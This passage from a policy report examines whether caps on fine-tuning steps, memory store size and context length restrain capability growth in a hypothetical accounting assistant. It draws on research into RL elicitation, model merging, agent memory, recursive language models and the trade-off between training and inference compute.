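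The level at which the curve flattens depends on the model and how it is trained, not on the number of steps. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised that level from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Most adaptations are too short to reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau typically appears only late in training, and that a simpler rule also fits before then: performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Under that rule, going from 100 steps to 1,000 improves performance as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each step adds less than the one before, which is a problem for a step limit because the steps it permits are the most productive ones.

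The model learns nothing from some training steps. If every attempt at a problem receives the same reward, the method has no better attempts to reinforce, so the problem contributes no gradient. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they stopped repeating problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, the runs on a single problem kept improving on the test long after the model had mastered that problem, while the run on 1,209 problems improved little after round 1,000.

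Further training can also reduce ability, as the 100,000-problem run in *LIMO* showed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning and found that accuracy fluctuated as training changed more of the weights, so more weight change doesn't reliably mean more ability.

### Gains with no gradient step

Averaging saved copies from one training run can improve a model without any further training, and the same is true of models that different people trained separately. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey the methods. In a common one, an engineer starts with two models that others fine-tuned from the same base, subtracts the base's weights from each, and adds both differences back to the base:

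merged weights = base + a × (model 1 − base) + b × (model 2 − base)

The engineer, or an automatic search, tries values of a and b and keeps the pair that scores best on some test. *Model Merging* (2026) describes combining an English-language mathematics model with models fine-tuned in Romanian, Dutch, German or Japanese, all built on Mistral-7B. The merged models solved translated GSM8K problems 10% to 20% more accurately than either parent. Neither parent combined the two skills well, and the merging involved no training on mathematics in those languages.

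In *Black-box Model Merging for Language-Model-as-a-Service with Massive Model Repositories* (2025), a search over more than 100 models, none trained for the target task, produced a combination that beat the best single model. But when the same method merged several specialist models into one, the merged model scored 38.03 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 56.07 for the separate specialists.

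Someone took the gradient steps behind these models, but perhaps years earlier and at another company, so a rule that counts only the operator's own steps or tokens would record zero. A limit on the distance between the approved weights and the current ones would detect the merge, which is an advantage of measuring the weights directly. It would not show whether the merged model had learned to do mathematics in Romanian or had become worse at both mathematics and Romanian.

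### Whether the base model already had the ability

Defenders of input caps argue that when a small update produced a large gain, it only brought out what the base model had already learned, so the cap did hold back new learning. The researchers who ran the experiments mostly agree that the updates drew on earlier learning. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model's original training included large amounts of reasoning, which the 1,000 examples just activated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets that result the same way.

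The best evidence comes from *LIMO*, in which Ye and colleagues trained two models of the same size on the same 817 examples. The older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, had weaker mathematical data in its original training. It scored 10.0% on AIME24, while the newer model scored 57.1%. The update was identical, so the difference must lie in the starting models.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement came from something already in the model or from the training procedure. The gains largely vanished on a newer contest, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

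Researchers disagree about what happened. One explanation is that a detail of the training method amplifies the model's existing habits, and this Qwen model tends to reason in a code-like style that suits mathematics. Another is that the model had already seen the test. It could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly made arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards brought steady improvement on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards make the model switch to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that this training makes the model's output less varied and more confident.

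*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison of two versions of an OLMo-2 model, both trained on exactly the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, even though the only difference between the versions was that one had trained on a further 5 billion tokens beforehand.

Researchers have long disputed whether correct rewards can do more than bring out existing ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will nearly always fail on a single try, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If training raises the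 2% to 70%, the single-attempt score jumps even though the model could already reach the answer.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one science and mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest solvable GSM8K questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered. Training appeared to make the model more reliable on a slightly narrower range of problems.

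Later work supports much of this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined 20 public models, each trained from a model that already reasoned at length. Most of the change came from finishing before the token limit when that limit was tight, and from being right more often when it was generous. Problems that the earlier model had failed in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of any gain. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained version had solved, 3.5% held up on closer checking. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which answers were 25% shorter and the first-attempt success rate was 7.2 points higher. The same seems to apply to facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models recall trivia on early attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

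However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This gain didn't show in the total number of solvable problems, because even more problems became unsolvable. Some of the gain could be luck, since a problem with a one in 500 chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for a second experiment, in which training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its 256-attempt score above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains beyond the base model's abilities, and explains that standard training struggles to achieve them because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt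 at a problem fails.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the type of task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to use a search tool. Reinforcement learning added nothing on pure reasoning, but on questions that required one search to build on another, the model could solve a net four more than before. Fine-tuning on example solutions reduced that number by four. The experiment was small, with one 7-billion-weight model and 200 training problems. The paper's explanation, a compromise between the two sides, is that training only makes existing strategies more likely, but combining those strategies can let the model solve new tasks.

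*s1* and *LIMO* are also hard to class as pure elicitation. Both trained a model on reasoning from stronger models, and Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training, unlike reinforcement learning, can extend the range of problems a model solves. A thousand examples may therefore both elicit existing abilities and add new ones, and neither paper separates the two effects.

### Why a rule should count both

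The experiments with many attempts give a further reason to count elicitation as capability growth. An accountant cannot use an assistant that balances a ledger once in 256 attempts, because finding the good attempt would take longer than doing the work. Misuse can also require a reliable model, as when someone has one chance to break into a network before the alarm goes off. But someone who can test each attempt cheaply and privately could already have run the old model 256 times, so the update mainly saves them money rather than letting them do something new.

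The elicitation account also makes a cap on update volume harder to set. If a small update draws out abilities the base model already has, its effect depends on the base model, which a count of steps or tokens doesn't measure. The 817 examples improved a newer model far more than an older one, and TinyLoRA needed fewer trained parameters on larger models. The same limit could therefore be tight for one generation of models and loose for the next.

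The account does suggest a useful check that the accounting company could run before choosing a step limit. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's 256-attempt score as a rough upper bound and measure how far the trained model's first-attempt score falls below it. The company could likewise give its starting model 256 attempts at each of the 200 test ledgers. If the model solved 95% of them within 256 attempts but only 45% on the first, the company should expect that even a modest update could close much of the gap. The check works only for tasks whose answers can be verified, and in the later experiments training sometimes went past the bound.

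### What a cap on steps or tokens can exclude

The size of an update limits how much information it can hold. An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers holds 208 bits, which is enough to adjust how a model reasons but not enough to store a page of tax law. Broad knowledge that the base model lacks has to come from training data, so a limit on that data restricts how much new knowledge can enter the weights.

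If the company takes its full 1,000 steps a month, with 32 conversations of 500 tokens in each step, it trains on 16 million tokens a month. At that pace, it would need 26 years to match the 5 billion tokens that separated the two OLMo-2 versions. Developers train new models on trillions of tokens. A limit of this size would make it very hard to make the assistant fluent in a language it barely knows, or to make the older Qwen model as good at mathematics as its successor.

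A step limit restricts the amount of training data only if the batch size is fixed. With 4 million tokens in each batch, 1,000 steps would cover 4 billion tokens and still comply. A rule meant to keep out new knowledge should therefore limit tokens directly and count repeated text only once, since repeating a text adds no new facts. It would also have to cover model merging, because the weights of another company's model may already contain that knowledge.

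Even then, the token cap limits the breadth of what the model can learn. Instructions for a single dangerous procedure might fill a few thousand tokens, a tiny part of the monthly allowance, so they could fit among the tax letters. A cap low enough to exclude them would stop the company from training at all.

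## Memory size and context length

The accounting company's other two rules limit the assistant's memory store to 1 gigabyte and its context window to 200,000 tokens. Neither rule applies to the model's weights, which can stay frozen while the assistant gets better at its work.

### One lesson from start to finish

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as finding and buying a product on a website. When the agent finishes a task, the model reads the record of the agent's actions, judges whether the agent succeeded, and writes up to three notes about what worked or what went wrong. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and one to five sentences of advice. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its notes to the model's instructions.

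Suppose the accounting assistant is checking a shop's ledger against its bank statement. The ledger lists card sales of $400, $350 and $250, but the statement shows a single deposit of $970, because the card processor combined the sales and kept a $30 fee. The assistant reports three missing payments, and the accountant rejects the result. The assistant then writes a note: "If a deposit matches no single sale, add up recent card sales, subtract the processor's fee and compare again." A month later, a café's statement has the same problem. The software retrieves the note, the assistant follows it, and the café's ledger balances.

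The advice takes up 110 bytes. A log of everything the model read and wrote during the failed attempt would be much larger. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' tests, an agent without memory processed about 50,000 tokens per task, which is 200,000 bytes at four bytes per token. The company's gigabyte could hold 5,000 logs of that size, or about nine million pieces of advice as short as this one. A log would take up as much space even if the task had taught the assistant nothing.

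The ReasoningBank files keep the original log of each task alongside the agent's notes, but the agent sees only the notes on later tasks. The main test, WebArena, has 684 tasks on imitation shopping sites, forums and similar websites. The agent could write at most three notes per task, or 2,052 in total. At 500 bytes each, the notes would fill about 1 megabyte, while logs of 200,000 bytes each would fill 137 megabytes. An operator could therefore meet a tighter limit on memory size by deleting the logs, which make up more than 99% of the total, without changing the agent's performance.

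In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, an agent without memory was asked when a customer had made their first purchase on a site. It looked only at a list of recent orders and gave the latest date. When the agent had such notes from earlier tasks, it opened the full order history and found the right date. In another task, a note about filtering products by category reduced the work from 29 steps to 10.

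### Gains and store sizes

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the lessons in one document, a playbook, which the model reads on every task. After each practice task, one copy of the model works out the lessons and another turns them into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the playbook and merges near-duplicates.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores cases, each recording a task, the agent's plan for it and whether the plan succeeded. The agent retrieves similar cases when it plans a new task. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compares more than ten memory systems on the same sequences of tasks. It also introduces ReMem, a system that lets the agent delete and reorganise memories while it works.

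| Memory system | Test and model | Score without the memory | Score with it | Size of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | At most 2,052 notes, about 1 megabyte |
| Playbook | AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 | About 54 kilobytes |
| Memento | Web research questions, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 59.9 | 66.6 | About 3,000 cases |
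| ReMem | Four simulated environments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57 | 78 | Grows with the tasks, less what the agent deletes |

The playbook's size is an estimate based on the paper's token counts for a shorter training run, in which the playbook added about 13,600 tokens to each model call. The baseline for ReMem is an agent that reasoned between actions but kept no strategies from earlier tasks.

These gains did not depend on a better model or a human teacher. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the same model to attempt the tasks, find the lessons and write the entries. When they withheld the correct answers to the practice tasks, and the model could learn only from signals such as whether its code ran, the playbook still raised the AppWorld score to 57.2. In ReasoningBank, the model judged its own success on shopping tasks correctly only 72.7% of the time, but the notes still helped. These models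 are no longer current, but the playbook also raised the score of a newer one, GPT-5.1, from 54.2 to 65.8 on the easier part of AppWorld.

Over five rounds of practice, Memento's accuracy with the best version of its memory rose from 80.5% to 85.4%. A version without stored cases rose from 78.7% to 84.5%, so most of the improvement between rounds must have another cause. Stronger evidence that the memory helps comes from three sets of questions unlike those that supplied the cases, on which it added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

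Memory also helps more with some kinds of work than others. In Wei and colleagues' tests on single questions, mostly in mathematics and science, ReMem raised Claude's average only from 0.54 to 0.58. Across their datasets, the gain correlated with how similar the tasks were to each other, at 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. Ledgers are very similar to each other, so the accounting assistant should benefit from memory.

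The company's one-gigabyte limit could hold all these memories many times over. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which also has an agent learn how to write its playbooks, produced texts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, or roughly 6 to 344 kilobytes. A size limit would have to be in kilobytes to restrain gains of this kind, and even that might not be enough. Zhang, Hu and colleagues limited the playbook to 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000 tokens on a test of labelling figures in financial documents. The scores were 78.3, 78.4 and 78.6 respectively, compared with 70.7 without a playbook. The tightest limit, about 40 kilobytes, is one 25,000th of what the company allows, and it did not lower the score.

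### When more memory makes agents worse

An agent can perform worse when it reads more of its own notes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues measured a success rate of 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with notes from one earlier task, 46.0% with notes from two, and 44.4% with notes from four. Memento scored highest with four cases and slightly lower with 32.

The stored notes can also deteriorate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an earlier memory system in which the model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes came to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory.

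Repeatedly rewriting memories can do harm more gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), models merged unrelated experiences and drew lessons that were too general, and each rewrite built on the mistakes of the one before. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had drawn its lessons from. Keeping the raw records worked better than the rewriting methods it was compared with.

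That seems to contradict ReasoningBank, where short notes scored 48.8 on WebArena, against 42.1 for a system that reused whole raw records. The results may conflict because ReasoningBank only adds notes and never rewrites old ones. The better memory was the larger one in one study and the smaller one in the other, so size does not indicate quality.

Wrong notes are another problem. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. Linking each note to its evidence reduced the rate at which memory turned successes into failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. The agent with linked notes scored 10.7 points higher than the agent without memory.

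Records of failed attempts can help or hurt an agent, depending on how it uses them. One of the simpler systems in Wei and colleagues' comparison retrieves similar past attempts and shows them to the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate on household tasks fell from 59% to 25% when its memory included failed attempts as well as successful ones. ReasoningBank's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 46.5% to 49.7% when it learned from failures too, presumably because it writes notes on what went wrong instead of presenting the failed attempt as an example.

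The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) warns that errors spread through a memory that grows without limit. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), adds that, over a long enough period, such a memory can be worse than none. A size limit meant to restrain capability growth could therefore make an agent more capable by forcing it to discard bad notes.

### What counts towards the gigabyte

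The rule should also specify whether the limit applies to the file on disk or to the unpacked text, because common compression software can shrink English text to about a third of its size. Counting the unpacked text deals with compressed files but not with summaries. The 110-byte note about card payments summarizes a 200,000-byte log, and no software can unpack it to show how much the assistant learned.

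Stored programs have no definite unpacked size. The playbooks of Zhang, Hu and colleagues include code that the agent can reuse. The accounting assistant might save a two-kilobyte program that calculates depreciation for any type of asset, price and purchase date. A table of the same answers could be larger than the whole store. The program also gives the same result every time for the same inputs, so it may improve the assistant's work more than megabytes of notes on depreciation would.

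A pointer takes up even less memory. A tax authority's guidance might run to thousands of pages, but its web address might take up only 60 bytes. If the rule counts only the address, the assistant can use any amount of outside material. But if it counts everything the address leads to, any assistant with web access will break the rule immediately. The company could instead count every place where the assistant can write, including shared folders and clients' spreadsheets. This would stop the assistant from keeping uncounted notes elsewhere but still let it look things up.

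Memory size is even harder to count when an assistant has many copies. Suppose 500 firms each use a copy, and all the copies share one store. When one copy works out how card payments appear on bank statements, the other 499 can use its note the next day. The group gains experience 500 times as fast as a single copy, but the note still takes up 110 bytes. If each copy instead has its own gigabyte and can ask the others for information, the group has 500 gigabytes and every copy complies with the limit. Different models can also share playbooks. A stronger model's playbooks can be passed to a weaker one, and *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that its playbooks lost less of their value in such transfers than those of an earlier method.

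The assistant could also improve while its store stays the same. In one version of Memento, Zhou and colleagues use gradient steps to train a small separate network that predicts which stored cases will help with a new task. These steps don't change the language model, so the company's limit on training steps would cover them only if it applied to every trained part of the system.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

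An assistant can learn from its input without any memory store. Suppose an accountant's message lists bank entries with their categories, such as "SHELL 0443: fuel" and "STAPLES 118: office supplies", and ends with "BP 1187". The model will probably answer "fuel", because it has picked up the task and the format from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, and the next conversation starts without the examples unless the software supplies them again. Notes retrieved from a memory store also reach the model as input, so the context limit restricts how much of its memory the assistant can use at once.

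Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers in-context learning even more data-efficient than reinforcement learning. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that models of this class have been exciting since GPT-3 because they can keep learning in context. He also told companies considering training their own models that copying a full reinforcement-learning process may not suit most of them. If he is right about in-context learning, a ban on changing the weights would not restrict the most data-efficient form of learning.

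A longer window fits more examples, but the number of examples is a poor guide to what the model learns from them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 all the worked examples they had, or as many as would fit. Its AppWorld score rose from 42.4 to 46.0 with the examples, and to 59.4 when it was given a playbook of lessons from the same practice tasks instead. On a test of financial calculations, its score fell from 67.5 to 67.0 with the examples but rose to 85.5 with the playbook.

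### Advertised and usable length

A model's advertised context window is the amount of text it accepts, which can be much more than it uses well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token window, on tasks that depend on different amounts of the text. The easiest task was finding one phrase hidden in unrelated material, which strong models do almost perfectly even in very long texts.

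GPT-5 did much worse when it had to classify nearly every line of a text and combine the results. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on texts of 131,000 tokens, less than half its context window. When the answer depended on nearly every pair of lines, it scored 0.1 on texts of only 32,000 tokens. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of lines, so 1,000 lines form 499,500 pairs and 2,000 lines form almost two million.

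The usable length of a window therefore depends on the task. Cutting GPT-5's window from 272,000 tokens to 50,000 would have made no difference for comparing pairs, because the model was already failing at 32,000. A better model could do far more with the same window. These scores are dated, since newer models have overtaken GPT-5 and some accept a million tokens. But under a rule based only on advertised length, a model that uses its whole window well would still count the same as one that uses a tenth of it.

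### Working past the window

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a notation that makes clear what a context limit restricts. Let x be the whole sequence of text that has accumulated during a task, and let Π(x) be the part that the software shows the model at a given step. The company's rule then reads:

length of Π(x) ≤ 200,000 tokens at every step

The rule does not limit the length of x. The software can select a new Π(x) at each step, and with good selections the system can process far more text than the window holds.

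The most common method is for the model to summarise what it has read when the window is nearly full, then continue with the summary. This works if the early details no longer matter, but the summary can leave out something the model needs later. Another method is for the main agent to hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which is another copy of the model with its own empty window and returns only a short result.

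Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's recursive language models combine sub-agents with code. The software stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. It gives the model only the text's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing parts of it. The model then writes a program that might split the text into 500 pieces, call a language model on each and save the answers in another variable. The main model receives a short extract of the output, writes more code if necessary and finally names the variable that holds the answer.

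The researchers compared this method with GPT-5 alone and with an agent that summarises.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarising | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Questions about computer code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Classifying and combining lines | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing pairs of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

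GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents did not fit in its context window. The recursive system handled texts up to 40 times as long as that window, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. The researchers estimate that just having GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, read all the documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The system cost less because its programs could search the documents and skip most of them.

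Other methods can also handle inputs longer than the context window. OpenCode, a general coding agent, scored 94.0 on the research questions when the researchers put the documents in a file, and zero when they put the documents in the prompt. Recursion mattered more for comparing pairs, where OpenCode scored 4.8 even with the file. Letting the sub-agents call further sub-agents, up to three levels deep, raised the recursive system's score on that task from 58.0 to 76.0.

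The accounting company's limit would do little to restrict such a system, as a rough calculation shows. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the main model's window, the window has room for 100 turns. If the code in each turn makes 1,000 calls, and each call reads up to 200,000 tokens, the system can read 20 billion tokens in a single task without any call exceeding the limit.

In practice, errors and cost become problems much earlier. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made many more programming errors than GPT-5. On a task that involved classifying and combining lines, its score fell from 48.0 to 26.0 when its sub-agents could call sub-agents of their own. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports redundant calls, long delays and explosive growth in token use. These problems depend on the model and may shrink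 with training. After Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive work from unrelated tasks, its results on the four tasks improved by a median of 28%.

The method can also help when the prompt is short but the reasoning is long. On a set of problems made of many dependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints on how to divide the problems. Without the hints, however, the recursive model solved only 5.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.2 alone. To restrain such systems, the company would have to limit the total computation per task instead of the length of each call.

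### What tight limits do achieve

A memory limit works best against bulk storage. An assistant can condense a method into a sentence, but it can't condense 10,000 account numbers that way, because none of them follows from the others. If a client's personal details take up 100 bytes, a 40-kilobyte store holds the details of at most 400 clients, and a thief can get no more than that. The company's present limit of one gigabyte would allow the details of ten million clients, so it doesn't protect an accounting firm in this way.

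People can also read a small store. Forty kilobytes is about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 English words, which takes half an hour at 250 words a minute. Reading a full gigabyte at that speed would take 12,500 hours, more than six years of full-time work. Reviewers can also remove what they find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that a playbook allows selective deletion when privacy law requires it or an expert spots a mistake. Deleting a note is much simpler than removing a fact from a model's weights, although the reviewer also has to find any later notes that the assistant derived from it. Reviewers need the notes to be in plain language, so the company would have to forbid private abbreviations and compressed files.

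When its memory is full, the assistant has to delete something to store anything new. This helps clear out last year's tax rates and a former client's details. But the assistant, or the software that manages its memory, chooses what to delete, and could sensibly keep the notes that help most often. Over time, a tight limit would remove facts about individual clients and leave short, general lessons, so it would protect privacy more than it would limit skill.

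Context limits have other uses. A shorter window reduces how much confidential material a single call can expose. Limiting conversation length can help where a chatbot's safeguards weaken over many exchanges, one of the concerns behind the U.S. Senate's bill on minors' data. Both uses apply within a conversation, so software that passes summaries between calls can undermine them.

### Limits on content and retention

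The company could limit what goes into the store instead of limiting its size. When the model compares several attempts at a task, ReasoningBank instructs it not to mention specific websites, queries or text, so that its notes will apply to other tasks. The same instruction would keep most personal data out of the accounting assistant's memory, but it would also fill that memory with the kind of general lessons that make an agent more capable.

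A content rule aimed at capability would have to do the reverse, letting the assistant record that a client pays rent quarterly but not how to balance ledgers. But many notes about a client also convey methods. "This shop's card processor pays weekly and keeps 3%" is a fact about a client, but a capable model could infer the general method from it. A ban on stored programs would be easier to enforce because software can detect most code, but the assistant could still write procedures in English. The writers of a content rule also have to decide in advance what to forbid, so the rule offers little protection against abilities nobody has thought of.

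A retention limit, which deletes everything after a fixed time, avoids these problems of definition. It applies equally to a note, a program and a web address, whatever their size, and an auditor can check it from the dates. Rewritten information must keep its original date. If the software treats a rewritten 29-day-old note as new, the assistant can keep its contents indefinitely by rewriting it again before each deadline. The company's monthly fine-tuning creates another gap, because a conversation can change the model's weights before the software deletes it.

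The length of the retention period determines whether it limits the assistant's skill. The AppWorld playbook came from only 90 practice tasks, which a busy assistant might complete in a morning. With a 30-day limit, such an assistant would relearn its lessons long before it lost them all. Deleting the memory after every session would stop lessons from building up across sessions, but it would also erase everything the accountants want the assistant to remember.

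Unlike size limits or content rules, erasing an assistant's memory store restores the system that the company tested before release, as long as the weights and the scaffold have not changed. The company could erase the store every night except for notes that an employee has read and approved, and cap the approved notes at 40 kilobytes so that one person can reread them all in half an hour.

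## Why growth moves to inputs that are not capped

When the accounting assistant began to retry failed ledgers, its work improved and it cost more to run, but none of the company's four rules applied. The substitution argument generalises from cases like this one. It holds that a cap on one input redirects growth more than it stops it, because ability depends on several inputs that can partly replace one another, and developers keep looking for improvement.

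### Several inputs

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. One source is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers, which increases when the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Another is the scaffold, the software built around the model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Other sources include memory stores, sub-agents and restricted assets such as a government's unpublished list of software flaws.

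The inputs also reinforce one another. Goemans and colleagues note that elaborate scaffolds can add more to a strong base model than to a weak one, so a cap on training would also reduce how much a scaffold can add. How much the cap limits capability growth depends on how much of one input it takes to replace another.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early measurement of how much computation during play can replace training. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more computation. With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the computation during play to be just as strong. Jones was surprised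 that search could replace training so easily. He attributed this to search having to handle only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could save a factor of ten in training by using 10 to 100 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against public test results. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its token counts give about 1.2.)

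The number of extra tokens probably overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Under standard scaling rules, a developer with a tenth of the training compute would build a model about a third of the size. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four or five times the computation, though real models often depart from those rules.

The rate also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra inference as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another test. Sometimes a weaker model needs little extra inference to beat a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model,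 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The accounting company's monthly training is more like reinforcement learning than like building a new model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much inference gives the same gain as a given increase in reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much inference raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for reinforcement learning, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much training. A company that is not allowed to do ten times as much reinforcement learning could therefore get a similar benefit from about three times as much inference.

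Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because it rests on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes. Better training methods may also have improved the returns since then. If a better method doubled the slope, the company would need ten times as much inference instead of three times as much. Inference also can't replace the first round of reinforcement learning, which is largely what teaches a model to make use of long reasoning.

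### What it costs to make up for a cap

A simple formula combines the two inputs:

effective compute = training compute × (inference multiple)^m

The inference multiple is how many times more inference the system uses than before, and m measures how well inference replaces training. Jones's rate gives an m of about 0.85, since 15 to the power 0.85 is 10. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a less favourable example in which 100 times the inference is worth ten times the training, so m is 0.5.

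Suppose the developer of the assistant's base model planned to train the next version with 10²⁵ FLOP, but a cap forces it to use less. The planned model would have used 2 cents' worth of inference per ledger. The table shows what work of the same quality costs under increasingly tight caps.

| Training compute allowed (FLOP) | Cost per ledger if m = 0.85 | Cost per ledger if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
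| 10²⁵ | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| 10²⁴ | $0.30 | $2 |
| 10²³ | $4.50 | $200 |
| 10²² | $67.50 | $20,000 |

For 10,000 ledgers a month at the more favourable rate, the bill rises from $200 to $3,000 under the first cut and $45,000 under the second. At $4.50 a ledger, the assistant may still be cheaper than a bookkeeper, but at $67.50 it may not be. Either price would matter little to someone who wants a single harmful piece of work. Ord (2025) raises the same concern in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that a user could apply a very large multiple to a few important tasks.

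The formula has no upper limit, but real performance levels off. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fit a formula that allows for this:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts at each problem. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. If a cap fixes N and D, more attempts shrink only the last term, and the other terms set a floor. Roberts and colleagues also fit a second formula, for the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It has no such floor, because a model with any chance of solving a problem will solve it given enough attempts. Both formulas count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so they suit only tasks whose answers can be checked.

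The same work shows that developers can plan for the substitution. A developer who expects to use many attempts should train a smaller model on more data than the usual rule gives, because each attempt then takes less compute. The experiments covered only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights.

### Distillation

A developer can also replace its own training with someone else's. In distillation, a strong teacher model answers many questions and writes out its reasoning. The developer then trains a student model to reproduce that text. *s1* did this on a small scale, with 1,000 examples.

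*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much the written reasoning adds. A small Llama model solved 0.76% of the GSM8K word problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers. After training on reasoning from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it solved 52% to 55%. On a harder mathematics test, training on final answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and the reasoning added at most five more points.

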